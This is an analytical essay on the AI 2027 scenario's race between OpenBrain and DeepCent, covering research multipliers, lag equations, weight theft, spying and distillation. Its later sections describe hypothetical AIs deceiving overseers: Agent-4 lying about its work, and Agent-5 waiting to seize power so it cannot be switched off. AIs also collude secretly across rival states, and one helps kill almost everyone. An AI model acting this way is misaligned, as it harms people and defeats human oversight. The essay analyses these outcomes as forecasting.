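In the first half of 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier was about 1.5, so a six-month lag represented nine months of unassisted research. In 2027 the multiplier changes a lot within a single lag, and the average depends on how it rises. If it grows by the same percentage every week from *a* to *b*, the average is (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*). Between June and August 2027 this gives:

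(25 − 10) ÷ ln(25/10) ≈ 16.4

Two months at 16.4 times the human pace is 2.7 research-years. The November figure of 24 research-years is the least certain. It falls to about 20 if the multiplier rises with the amount of research done instead of with time, or if it reaches 70 in October.

These amounts roughly agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland's separate estimates of the research between milestones. OpenBrain's multipliers imply 4.4 research-years from March to August, 24 from August to November and 70 from November to December, while the separate estimates are 4, 19 and 95. This agreement makes the story coherent, but it isn't evidence that any of the numbers are right.

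In November, DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in August, which puts it one milestone behind. DeepCent has a superhuman AI researcher, while OpenBrain has a superintelligent one.

The value of a lead also depends on when a company has it. A six-month lead is worth 4.7 research-years in August 2027, about six times as much as in mid-2026.

Ability grows more slowly than the count of research-years. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's model of diminishing returns, the gap in ability depends on the ratio between two companies' total research, not on the difference. In August 2027, OpenBrain's total is 15 research-years and DeepCent's is about 12.3. On the model's scale, this puts DeepCent's AIs behind by about half the distance between OpenBrain's median researcher and its best. The gap is roughly a fifth of that distance in mid-2026 and slightly more than twice that distance in November 2027. It therefore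 grows about tenfold over the story, while the gap in research-years grows thirtyfold.

### How the lag itself changes

Suppose that equally good AIs give both companies the same multiplier. Let *r* be DeepCent's relative research speed, its pace divided by the pace OpenBrain had when its AI was equally good. In one month, DeepCent then covers the ground that OpenBrain covered in *r* months, so:

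change in lag per month = 1 − *r*

The multiplier has dropped out of the equation. Faster AI research doesn't by itself change the follower's lag, because the follower gets the same acceleration when it reaches the same level. If *r* is 1, the lag stays constant. If *r* is 0.5, DeepCent falls about two weeks further behind every month, whether the multiplier is 2 or 200.

The gap in capability grows even if the lag in months stays constant. If DeepCent had stayed two months behind until November, the gap would have grown from 2.7 research-years in August to 21. The extra month of lag in the scenario adds only another 3 research-years, so most of the widening comes from OpenBrain's acceleration.

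AI 2027 says that with the new American chip controls of August 2027, the gap is more likely to lengthen than shorten. The equation implies that the lag was already lengthening before the controls, because it lengthens whenever *r* is below 1 and DeepCent already had much less compute than OpenBrain. Stricter controls would only lower *r* further.

For the lag to shrink, *r* must be above 1. That could happen if OpenBrain slowed down, if DeepCent obtained secrets that saved it research, or if DeepCent had more chips than OpenBrain had at the same level. DeepCent could meet the last condition even while it has fewer chips than OpenBrain has now, because both companies' compute is growing. On Dean's figures, OpenBrain's compute grows by about 9% a month between February and August 2027, so a company with half of it has as much as OpenBrain had about eight months earlier. If DeepCent's lag reached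 eight months, it would have as many chips as OpenBrain had at that stage, and the lag would stop growing. In a slow race this would limit how far a follower with half the compute could fall behind, but in AI 2027 OpenBrain reaches superintelligence long before the limit matters.

### Whether the lags fit "half the pace"

DeepCent's lag resets to near zero in February 2027, when China steals Agent-2. If the AI Futures Project's "half the pace" figure for August means an *r* of 0.5, the lag should be three months by August and four and a half by November. The scenario instead gives lags of two and three months, which both imply an *r* of about 0.67. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even true lags of 2.5 and 3.5 months would imply an *r* of about 0.6.

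"Half the pace" can't refer to the two companies' relative speeds in August. DeepCent's AIs give it a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain's give it 25, so DeepCent would go at only 40% of OpenBrain's pace even with equal compute. Its shortage of chips would reduce this to between 20% and 30%.

An average since the theft fits better. Between February and August, OpenBrain makes about 4.7 research-years of progress. DeepCent reaches OpenBrain's June level, which is about 2 research-years of progress, or around 40% as much. A writer might fairly round that to half. On this reading, DeepCent falls behind at first because it has less compute, and then its weaker AIs slow it down further.

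The difference could also come from how much a shortage of chips slows research. The table shows the lags under several assumptions, starting from zero in February.

| Assumption | Lag in August | Lag in November |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the scenario | 2 months | 3 months |
| *r* stays at 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Speed is proportional to compute, and DeepCent always has half of OpenBrain's current compute | 2.6 | 3.6 |
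| Having half the compute reduces speed to 76% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Having three-eighths of the compute reduces speed to 68% | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The third row allows for growth in compute. In August, DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain, but about 60% of what OpenBrain had in June, when OpenBrain's AI was as good as DeepCent's is in August. This accounts for part of the difference.

The last two rows use Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that a tenth of the compute means 40% of the speed:

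*r* = 0.4^(log₁₀(OpenBrain's compute ÷ DeepCent's compute))

The version with three-eighths of the compute matches the scenario's lags almost exactly. Three-eighths is the low end of the range the scenario's figures allow. The match may be a coincidence, since the 40% is a guess. But the lags are easier to defend than the phrase "half the pace", because they don't require research speed to fall in direct proportion to compute.

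The penalty could be harsher. A company with few chips can choose its experiments carefully, but a training run of a given size takes twice as long on half the chips. Agent-4 takes OpenBrain about three weeks to train on a large part of its main cluster, so a project with half as many chips would need about six. *r* could be close to 0.5 if progress depends mainly on training new models, and well above that if it depends mainly on small experiments.

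Stolen secrets might account for the difference. One spy remains at OpenBrain until August and passes on the design of Agent-3. If *r* is 0.5, his information would need to have saved DeepCent about a month by then. After August, without him, the lag should grow by half a month each month and reach three and a half months by November, close to the stated three.

If DeepCent made little progress during the month it needed to get Agent-2 running efficiently, it was already a month behind in March. To be only two months behind in August, it would have had to work at about 80% of OpenBrain's speed from then on. That is hard to reconcile with half the pace, unless half is an average.

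The ending in which the race continues allows another rough check. AI 2027 describes China's DeepCent-2 as mildly superhuman in early 2028. At an *r* of 0.67, DeepCent would be four months behind OpenBrain in February 2028, at the level OpenBrain had reached in October 2027. OpenBrain was then using Agent-4, which the scenario describes as somewhat superhuman.

The inconsistency matters little for the plot. With the longer lags, DeepCent would have matched OpenBrain's May version in August and the early-July version in November. It would have been further behind on both dates, but OpenBrain's leaders could still have cited a competitor only months behind.

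### How large a lead would be decisive

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had earlier considered how much a lead is worth in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discussed whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, he thought that reaching strong superintelligence months before anyone else could be enough. He expected growth to speed up after a "crossover" point, which would increase the leading project's chances. After the crossover, most of the improvement in an AI comes from the AI's own work, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from a reading group on the book.

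OpenBrain passes something like this point in mid-2027, when most of its human researchers have nothing left to contribute. But its AIs that summer are still far below what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. In his model, an AI becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation before it reaches that level. His argument supports the claim that months could matter a great deal at the end of such a process, but it applies less to a two-month lead in August.

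Bostrom also distinguished takeoffs that last minutes to days, months to years, or decades to centuries. A two-month lag is longer than the fastest kind of takeoff, so the leader would finish before the follower began. In the slowest kind, the lag would hardly be noticeable. AI 2027's takeoff lasts nine months, so the outcome depends on the details. At an *r* of 0.67, DeepCent would be a little over three months behind when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December. DeepCent would still be close to OpenBrain's August level, almost two milestones behind.

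Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used nearly the same conversion as AI 2027. He argued that a three-year lead could be decisive if AI made technology advance 10 times faster, as could a 0.3-year lead if it advanced 100 times faster. Either lead equals 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace. OpenBrain's gap of 24 research-years in November comes close to this threshold. But Kokotajlo was writing about technology as a whole, including weapons and industry, while research-years in AI 2027 measure only progress in AI algorithms. A country has to turn better AI into better weapons before it gets the same advantage, and factories don't speed up as much as research on a computer.

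The post was a reply to people who thought no single project could get so far ahead. They expected trade and theft to spread innovations between many projects, so that the leader's rivals would always be only slightly less powerful and could form coalitions against it. In AI 2027, theft does bring DeepCent within two months of the leader, but once progress accelerates, a project that is only months behind can still be much less capable.

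To keep the gap from growing beyond the nine months of research that separated the companies in mid-2026, secrets would have to reach DeepCent within 12 days in August 2027, six days in September and about one day in November. Kokotajlo made an exception to his argument for this case, in which leaks speed up along with research. A human spy seems unlikely to keep up, since that would mean passing on a year of discoveries every week. Discoveries might reach DeepCent fast enough if an AI copied files automatically or if a company released its work immediately.

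In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said that a key argument in the post had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version. The 30-year figure is therefore better treated as an illustration than an established threshold.

"The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. OpenBrain's lead is only three months, so the comparison doesn't directly support the idea that its lead would be decisive, though it doesn't rule it out.

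AI 2027 doesn't treat the November gap as decisive. In the ending where the race continues, DeepCent's AI is still strong enough months later to bargain with OpenBrain's.

### When the gap would stop growing

The gap grows quickly only while the leader's multiplier is rising. If OpenBrain's multiplier had stayed at 3 after the theft, a three-month lag in November would have represented nine months of research, the same as the six-month lag in mid-2026. With an *r* of 0.67, the lag would keep growing by a month every three months, and the gap by one research-year per calendar year. That growth would be steady, but much slower than the jump from 2.7 to 24 research-years in a single season. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implied a multiplier of about 2.8, so the evidence at that date was still compatible with either steady or rapid growth in the gap.

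A limit to algorithmic progress would let DeepCent close the capability gap completely. In September, OpenBrain is close to the limits of the approach behind Agent-4, according to the AI Futures Project. Suppose it ran out of improvements in October, eight months after the theft, and found no new approach. At an *r* of 0.67, DeepCent would need 12 months to make the same progress and would catch up in February 2028, four months after OpenBrain stopped improving. At an *r* of 0.5, it would catch up in June 2028. Both countries would then have equally good AIs, though OpenBrain could run more copies of them.

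OpenBrain's lead would then be worth only what the company could achieve with better AI in those four to eight months. That might still be a lot if its AIs could disable Chinese datacentres or find a new approach before DeepCent caught up. In the scenario, they find a new approach. Agent-5, which arrives in November, has a substantially different design, so OpenBrain keeps advancing and the gap keeps widening.

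The size of the gap also depends on how much research each step takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher is 2.3 to 380 research-years. At the low end, the 2.7 research-years between the companies in August would be more than the whole step. At the high end, OpenBrain would not have a superintelligent AI researcher by November, its multiplier would be well below 250, and DeepCent would trail by only a small part of the step. The same two-month lag could mean that DeepCent's AIs are far behind OpenBrain's or nearly as good.

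Even an accurate measure of ability in AI research would leave out much of what matters to the two governments. They worry about particular tasks, such as breaking into a defended network or finding nuclear submarines. A small difference in ability may be decisive if it means OpenBrain's AIs can do one of these tasks and DeepCent's can't, while a difference of many research-years may not matter if both can do it or neither can.

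## Theft, espionage and imitation as ways to catch up

DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, although DeepCent has only about half as much compute. Its own research can't explain this, because a follower falls further behind every month if it works more slowly than the leader did at the same level. DeepCent narrows the gap by stealing one model and a steady supply of research secrets. In the real competition, training a model on a better model's answers became another prominent way to catch up in 2026.

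### Stealing Agent-1 or waiting

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders could take Agent-1 immediately, but they decide to wait for a better model, even though it may be out of reach by then.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could have sped up its research by nearly 50% with Agent-1's weights in early 2026. The benefit falls as China's own models improve. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) gives DeepCent an AI research speed multiplier of 1.15 at the end of 2025 and 1.5 a year later. Suppose the multiplier was about 1.3 in mid-2026 and rose steadily to 1.5 by the end of the year. Stealing Agent-1, with its original multiplier of 1.5, in mid-2026 would then have gained DeepCent only about 0.05 research-years before its own AI was just as useful. This ignores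 DeepCent's shortage of chips. Agent-2 has a multiplier of 3, so it gains DeepCent more than twice as much in a single month.

Waiting also helps because the lag starts growing again after a theft. The scenario's later lags imply that DeepCent falls about one month further behind every three months. At that rate, stealing only Agent-1, in mid-2026, would have left it almost five months behind in August 2027 instead of two. But the later theft might fail. If China was certain to get Agent-1, and a failed attempt on Agent-2 would have left DeepCent eight months behind by August, waiting gives the shorter expected lag only if the later theft has at least a 55% chance of success.

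Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* made a similar distinction. It conceded that losing GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, whereas losing a future AGI's weights would matter a great deal. It argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection first, because AI companies were already developing the important ones. China's spies in the scenario follow the same order, stealing secrets throughout but waiting to steal weights until a model can do much of the research itself.

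### What the weights are worth

RAND, an American research institute, has pointed out that a model's weights embody everything its developer spent on data, algorithms and compute. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain when it steals OpenBrain's weights in February 2027. The theft gives it the same AI as OpenBrain, though it still has to run that AI on its own chips.

The table shows how Dean expected the two projects to develop around the theft. The security levels run from 1 to 5.

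| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Security of OpenBrain's weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security of OpenBrain's secrets | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain employees leaking to China | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent's slowdown from sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
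| OpenBrain's slowdown from sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Before the theft, OpenBrain's multiplier is a third higher than DeepCent's. Two months afterward, it is only a quarter higher, even though both multipliers have more than doubled. By August, it is two and a half times as high as DeepCent's, and by December it is five times as high.

Stolen weights lose their value quickly when the leader is accelerating. If DeepCent had run Agent-2 without improving it, its multiplier would have stayed at 3. OpenBrain also had a multiplier of 3 in January, but that is 30% of its multiplier in June and 12% of its multiplier in August. DeepCent reaches 10 in August because it has trained Agent-2 further and learned about OpenBrain's newer methods.

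In the scenario, the other American companies release AIs in July 2027 that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, presumably Agent-2. They do this without stealing anything, though ideas do spread between American companies. Their AIs roughly match what China stole in February, which suggests that the theft saved DeepCent about five months. These companies are six months behind OpenBrain in July, whereas DeepCent is two months behind in August.

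This comparison probably exaggerates the value of theft. DeepCent's two months apply to its best internal AI, but the six months apply to models the American companies have released, and those companies may have better ones in-house.

### What the secrets are worth

Algorithmic secrets narrow the difference in methods because DeepCent can learn from them which designs work and which experiments it can skip, but it still has to train the resulting model. By August its spies have reported the capabilities and design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent has neither model, and it has half of OpenBrain's compute to build its own versions.

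Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A later RAND report explains that a company can keep its weights in a few secure places, while its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to these insights in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory.

He assumes that 0.5% of these employees were leaking to China, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The rate peaks at 1% in 2026, which gives China 20 sources among 2,000 people. After the theft, OpenBrain restricts access to its newest methods, which is easier because AI now does most of the work. By August only 200 people have access, and one of them is a spy. The presence of that spy is far from certain, since ten participants in a security workshop gave a 51% chance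 that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include a spy or someone acting under coercion, even if the government had tried to exclude them.

Leaks alone don't bring DeepCent any closer in the scenario. It has its largest number of sources in December 2026, but Dean still puts it about six months behind until the theft. The leaks may have kept it from falling further behind, since at its later pace it would have lost another two months in the second half of 2026. But China was also pooling its chips then, so the leaks can't be the whole explanation.

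Russia gets even less from spying. Its agents routinely steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia can't do much with them because it has no serious AI project of its own. It also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails.

### Why failed sabotage and better security matter

The United States could have offset part of China's gain by slowing DeepCent down. Its cyberattacks in February fail mainly because China has isolated its main site, but Dean's figures suggest that the American advantage in hacking was also too small. He measures an AI's hacking ability by how long a team of five top professionals would need to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. In the same workshop, participants thought American AIs would need about a 23-fold advantage on a similar measure to extend the US lead by at least a month within three months. Dean gives OpenBrain an advantage of about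 2.5 times around the time of the theft, 4 times in August and 50 times in December.

Sabotage therefore becomes effective only at the end of the year, when Dean expects it to slow DeepCent by 40%. If it had been that effective since February, DeepCent would have been 3.6 months behind in August instead of two. China's attacks on OpenBrain achieve little throughout. The table gives a 3% reduction for August, which would mean that they cut OpenBrain's multiplier from 25.8 to 25, but a footnote in the supplement gives a cut from 27.78 to 25, which is 10%. These estimates are very uncertain. If attacking turns out to be much easier than defending, both projects could lose a lot of time.

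OpenBrain's security improves soon after the theft. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, a second theft like the first would take more than three months, and American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect preparations for a more ambitious one. This delay removes most of the benefit. If China started stealing OpenBrain's best model in August, it would have the complete model in November at the earliest. By then DeepCent has reached OpenBrain's August level through its own work.

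OpenBrain can protect its lead with imperfect security as long as stealing a model would take DeepCent longer than building an equivalent one. This condition is easier to meet when DeepCent is close behind. If DeepCent were eight months behind, a stolen model that arrived three months after OpenBrain built it would still save DeepCent five months.

In August the US government starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy. China's leaders consider trying to steal the weights again, but for now DeepCent has to train its own models. It has nothing to offset its shortage of chips, so its lag grows to three months by November.

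### Whether China would steal exactly one model

Dean rates security on a scale from RAND. A company at level 3 can withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees with budgets of up to $1 million. At level 4 it can withstand ordinary operations by state agencies with budgets of up to $10 million, and at level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Dean counts a company as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of preventing such attackers from stealing its best model within two months. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China makes the theft a national priority, so by these definitions it has no reliable defence.

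A successful theft is therefore one of the scenario's less surprising events. In a separate poll of 27 people at a security workshop in November 2024, 21 agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's best weights before 2030. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also places most companies at only security level 2 or 3.

Soon after publication, readers raised a more serious objection, asking why a state with spies inside OpenBrain would succeed in stealing only one model. The scenario's team agreed that China might well have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and described the choice as a toss-up. They settled on a single theft because OpenBrain could fairly easily make the next one slower and harder, and because China was close enough behind that another theft would gain it little.

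This reply depends on how quickly OpenBrain can improve its security. Dean expects it to go from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months, with help from the government and from AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* warns that level 5 could take five years of research and development. Dean's own polls also suggest some caution, since most of the 27 participants doubted that six months would be enough, even with a government budget of over $100 billion. A smaller group gave a 41.5% chance that one of the largest American AI datacentres would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement. Even so, OpenBrain doesn't need level 5 to make a second theft unattractive, and level 4 with a long delay might be enough.

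If China had obtained Agent-4 as soon as OpenBrain finished it in September, DeepCent would have been less than a month behind in November. Without any theft, DeepCent would probably have been at least six months behind in August. The number of models China steals, whether zero, one or two, therefore changes the lag more than any plausible error in the forecast of its chips.

### Learning from the answers of American models

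Distillation means training one AI to imitate the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, and OpenBrain makes Agent-3-mini this way as a cheaper version of Agent-3. A competitor can also distill a model without having its weights if it can ask the model enough questions. The security levels in Dean's supplement don't cover distillation by competitors.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic claimed that Chinese companies had stayed close to American ones partly through "distillation attacks", in which they used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also blamed smuggled chips and the use of restricted chips in datacentres outside China. Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they dealt with both problems, but that Chinese models might be only a few months behind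 if they didn't.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing Chinese companies of copying its models, because it sells access to those models and would benefit from the laws it asks for. The accusation may still be true, and Anthropic is well placed to notice suspicious accounts. OpenAI and Google have also condemned such copying, but they have the same interest.

Some of the evidence Anthropic cites comes from China. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that lets companies avoid building their own sources of training data, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that Chinese AI companies depend on. These accounts make it likely that distillation is common and useful, but they don't show how many months it saves.

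In the WeirdML analysis, open models trailed by almost twice as much on private tests as on public ones. That difference is compatible with a large effect, but it would also appear if companies had tuned their models to well-known tests.

Other parts of Anthropic's paper suggest that chips matter more than distillation. The paper credits Chinese companies with world-class talent and says their executives call compute a main constraint. It also notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so stricter chip controls would weaken it. Because the two channels overlap and Anthropic gives a single range for closing both, its estimate can't be used to work out how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation.

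The lower end of that range is plausible. If China was six months behind in mid-2026 and then worked at 75% of the speed American companies had at the same level, it would be 12 months behind two years later. AI 2027 implies about 67% for DeepCent, which would give a lag of 14 months. A 24-month lag would require a speed of only 25%, so closing both channels would have to slow Chinese research far more than DeepCent's chip shortage does in the scenario.

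Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, so DeepCent could learn from it then. But OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, and when it releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, that model is weaker than the Agent-3 of March. By then DeepCent is about to reach OpenBrain's June level, so it would learn little from imitating Agent-3-mini.

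Anthropic adds that Chinese companies use American models as tools in their own AI research. This gives them some of the speed-up that DeepCent gets from stolen weights, but only while American companies keep releasing models good enough to help.

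## How the race and slowdown endings change the lead

When OpenBrain's Oversight Committee votes in October 2027, the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Some of OpenBrain's researchers and executives expect the company to lose its lead if it slows down, unless the US government negotiates a last-minute treaty or sabotages the Chinese project, which would probably require military strikes. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

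### If the race continues

In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using in November. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China badly wants both countries to slow down because its General Secretary realises that a sufficiently advanced American AI could overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their case that the AIs are misaligned. The General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

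The argument against pausing changes from China being too close in October to China losing in November, so an extra month of lead hasn't made the Americans any more willing to stop. In its *Summary*, the AI Futures Project mentions another motive, that the company's leaders and the defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

In early 2028, China's DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so each copy does about a century's worth of thinking in the six months to mid-2028. By then, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. If DeepCent kept falling another month behind every three months, it would be a little over five months behind by mid-2028, close to the six-month lead that American officials had thought might leave an opponent defenceless.

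In the race ending, the United States doesn't win. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries arm themselves until 2029, when their AIs negotiate a peace. Each country agrees to replace its AI with Consensus-1, which Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 design together. Consensus-1 is supposed to help both countries flourish, but it has the misaligned goals of the two AIs that made it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

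### If OpenBrain slows down

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who help catch Agent-4 lying about its work. The company shuts Agent-4 down and switches to Safer-1, a new model that reasons in English so people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

OpenBrain last had a multiplier of 20 between June and August, so the change sets its AI back two to three months, which is at least as long as its lead over DeepCent.

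| Date | OpenBrain's best AI in use | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027, before the vote | Agent-4 | 70 | not given | OpenBrain two months ahead |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | about 20 | not given | OpenBrain's lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1, improved | not given | not given | About equal |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 | not given | Not given |
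| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 150 | OpenBrain slightly ahead |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | not given | not given | DeepCent close behind |

Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain needs about three months to build an equally capable AI that it can trust. Safer-4, the first superintelligence in the slowdown ending, arrives in April 2028, four months later than the first superintelligence in the race ending.

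OpenBrain's February lead is very short in calendar time. If its multiplier rose by the same percentage every day from 70 in January to 200 in February, it passed 150 about eight days before reaching 200. At that speed, eight days are worth about four years of unassisted research, almost as much as DeepCent's two-month lag was worth in September. OpenBrain could therefore lose its lead by pausing for little more than a week.

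### How extra compute pays for safety

OpenBrain regains the lead because the government gives it much more compute. In November, the President negotiates with the other leading American companies, whose bosses want to keep some of their power and don't trust OpenBrain's safety record. They accept a partial nationalisation in return for a place in the new project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five strongest companies after OpenBrain. Those companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

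OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, which is five times DeepCent's 10%. American companies and agencies hold another 20%, but these chips are in small clusters, serve critical purposes, or are too hard to secure.

The AI Futures Project suggests that OpenBrain might spend 40% of its compute, instead of 1%, on alignment training, which aims to give the AI the right goals. The table shows how long OpenBrain would then need to gain a two-month lead over DeepCent if both start with equally good AIs and DeepCent spends almost nothing on alignment. It also uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a tenth of the compute means 40% of the speed.

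| OpenBrain's choices | Its remaining compute relative to DeepCent's | DeepCent's relative research speed | Time to gain a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger, 1% on alignment | 2 times | 76% | 8 months |
| No merger, 40% on alignment | 1.2 times | 93% | 29 months |
| Merger, 1% on alignment | 5 times | 53% | 4 months |
| Merger, 40% on alignment | 3 times | 65% | 6 months |

The merger lets OpenBrain devote 40% of its compute to alignment and still pull ahead faster than it could have with neither the merger nor the extra alignment work. Devoting that much to alignment without the merger would use up nearly all of its compute advantage.

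Over the two months from December to February, the calculation in the last row would give OpenBrain a lead of about three weeks, compared with roughly eight days in the scenario. The difference may be because OpenBrain was slightly behind in December or needed time to connect its new chips.

American cyberattacks also help, because the attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December and 40% in February.

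The United States can use this method only once. After the merger, OpenBrain has no comparable American competitors whose compute it could buy if it had to stop again. The country also no longer has an independent project that could take over if OpenBrain's new AI turned out to be dangerous.

The merger also depends on unusually cooperative companies, which accept token payments and don't sue. The AI Futures Project concedes that taking their datacentres against their will would be a political and legal nightmare. In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the government would risk angering companies as powerful as Google, Meta and xAI. A commenter in the forum discussion *AGI probably not 2027* found the scenario's US executive branch implausibly far-sighted. These doubts are reasonable, especially as the President has only weeks to complete the merger. If he took until February, OpenBrain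 would have only twice DeepCent's compute until then.

### Why the lead doesn't bring victory

The AI Futures Project expects the leading country to gain a decisive military advantage by default. The others would then have to fight, make a deal or effectively surrender. In both endings, the two sides make a deal before the leader uses its advantage to defeat the other.

Factories can't expand as quickly as AI research. In 2028 both countries create special economic zones, where AIs manage the construction of robots and weapons with few regulations. In the race ending, the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and somewhat faster if it traded with the ordinary economy. At one doubling a year, a country that started three months early would have only 19% more robots and factories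 than its rival. By contrast, OpenBrain's research multiplier increased about tenfold between August and November 2027.

Better designs could still beat a force of similar size, but the designs most likely to overturn the military balance also need factories. One of Agent-5's possible weapons is a fleet of undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and could destroy them all at once. The AI Futures Project thinks this might take a few thousand drones.

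China can still deter an attack. Safer-3 tells the American President that the United States could eventually crush China, but that China might notice in time and start a war, possibly nuclear. China is already making vague threats. It had considered going to war in December if it couldn't get a mutual slowdown, and it was preparing to invade Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips. The President decides to try to win anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

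People's nuclear weapons also make Agent-5 cautious. It could plausibly seize power in December 2027, but people might still switch it off. It prefers the safer course of waiting a few years, because it would lose very little compared with the resources it hopes to collect in space. For the same reason, it would rather share with DeepCent-2 than fight. By 2029 the American lead belongs to Agent-5, which has no interest in an American victory.

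In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 in July 2028 that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 would offer for its help. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace China's government. The AIs also draft a public treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about this treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. Around 2030, China's AIs help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and elections follow.

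In the slowdown ending, the American lead affects how the AIs divide space, but the United States benefits from the deal mainly because its AI is loyal and China's isn't. DeepCent had suspected in January that its AI was misaligned, but it couldn't slow down without falling further behind, so it chose a quick fix that didn't work. OpenBrain could use its lead to work on safety, which was the most valuable use of the lead in this ending.

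This result depends on OpenBrain solving the alignment problem in about three months, which the AI Futures Project itself considers optimistic. If Safer-2 had also been misaligned and nobody had noticed, OpenBrain would have given up its lead without getting an aligned AI.

### Whether rival AIs could enforce a deal

Gatlen accepts that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI might both benefit from a deal, but doubts that they could carry it out. If Agent-5 is much more capable, it could hide something in the design of their joint successor that the weaker AI wouldn't notice. The weaker AI would then need much better terms to accept the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would offer. An AI's values may also be too closely connected to the rest of its design to extract and combine with another AI's. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values with over 99% accuracy would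 take Agent-5 more than a year.

The post also explains why a weaker AI would have bargaining power. DeepCent's AI might, for example, persuade China to bomb American datacentres. In Gatlen's illustration, a fight gives Agent-5 a 40% chance of taking control and DeepCent's AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. If each AI wants as large a share of the world's resources as possible, both would prefer any split that gives Agent-5 between 40% and 90% to fighting. A larger lead would reduce the share DeepCent's AI could demand, but it would still get something as long as it could do serious damage.

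Gatlen suggests the AIs could instead use a lottery with the same relative odds, giving Agent-5 an 80% chance of surviving and DeepCent's AI a 20% chance. The loser would have to delete itself, but neither AI could be sure the other would do so if it lost.

The AI Futures Project has a partial answer. The two countries replace their AIs and chips gradually and at the same pace. If one country breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, the new AIs on that 30% of its chips will fight it, and so will the other country. Once most chips run the new AI, cheating becomes extremely risky. This gives both sides a reason to finish the replacement, but it doesn't show that the weaker AI could check the design before the replacement began. Gatlen's objection about time is less serious, since DeepCent-2 is already superhuman in early 2028 and the deal comes in 2029.

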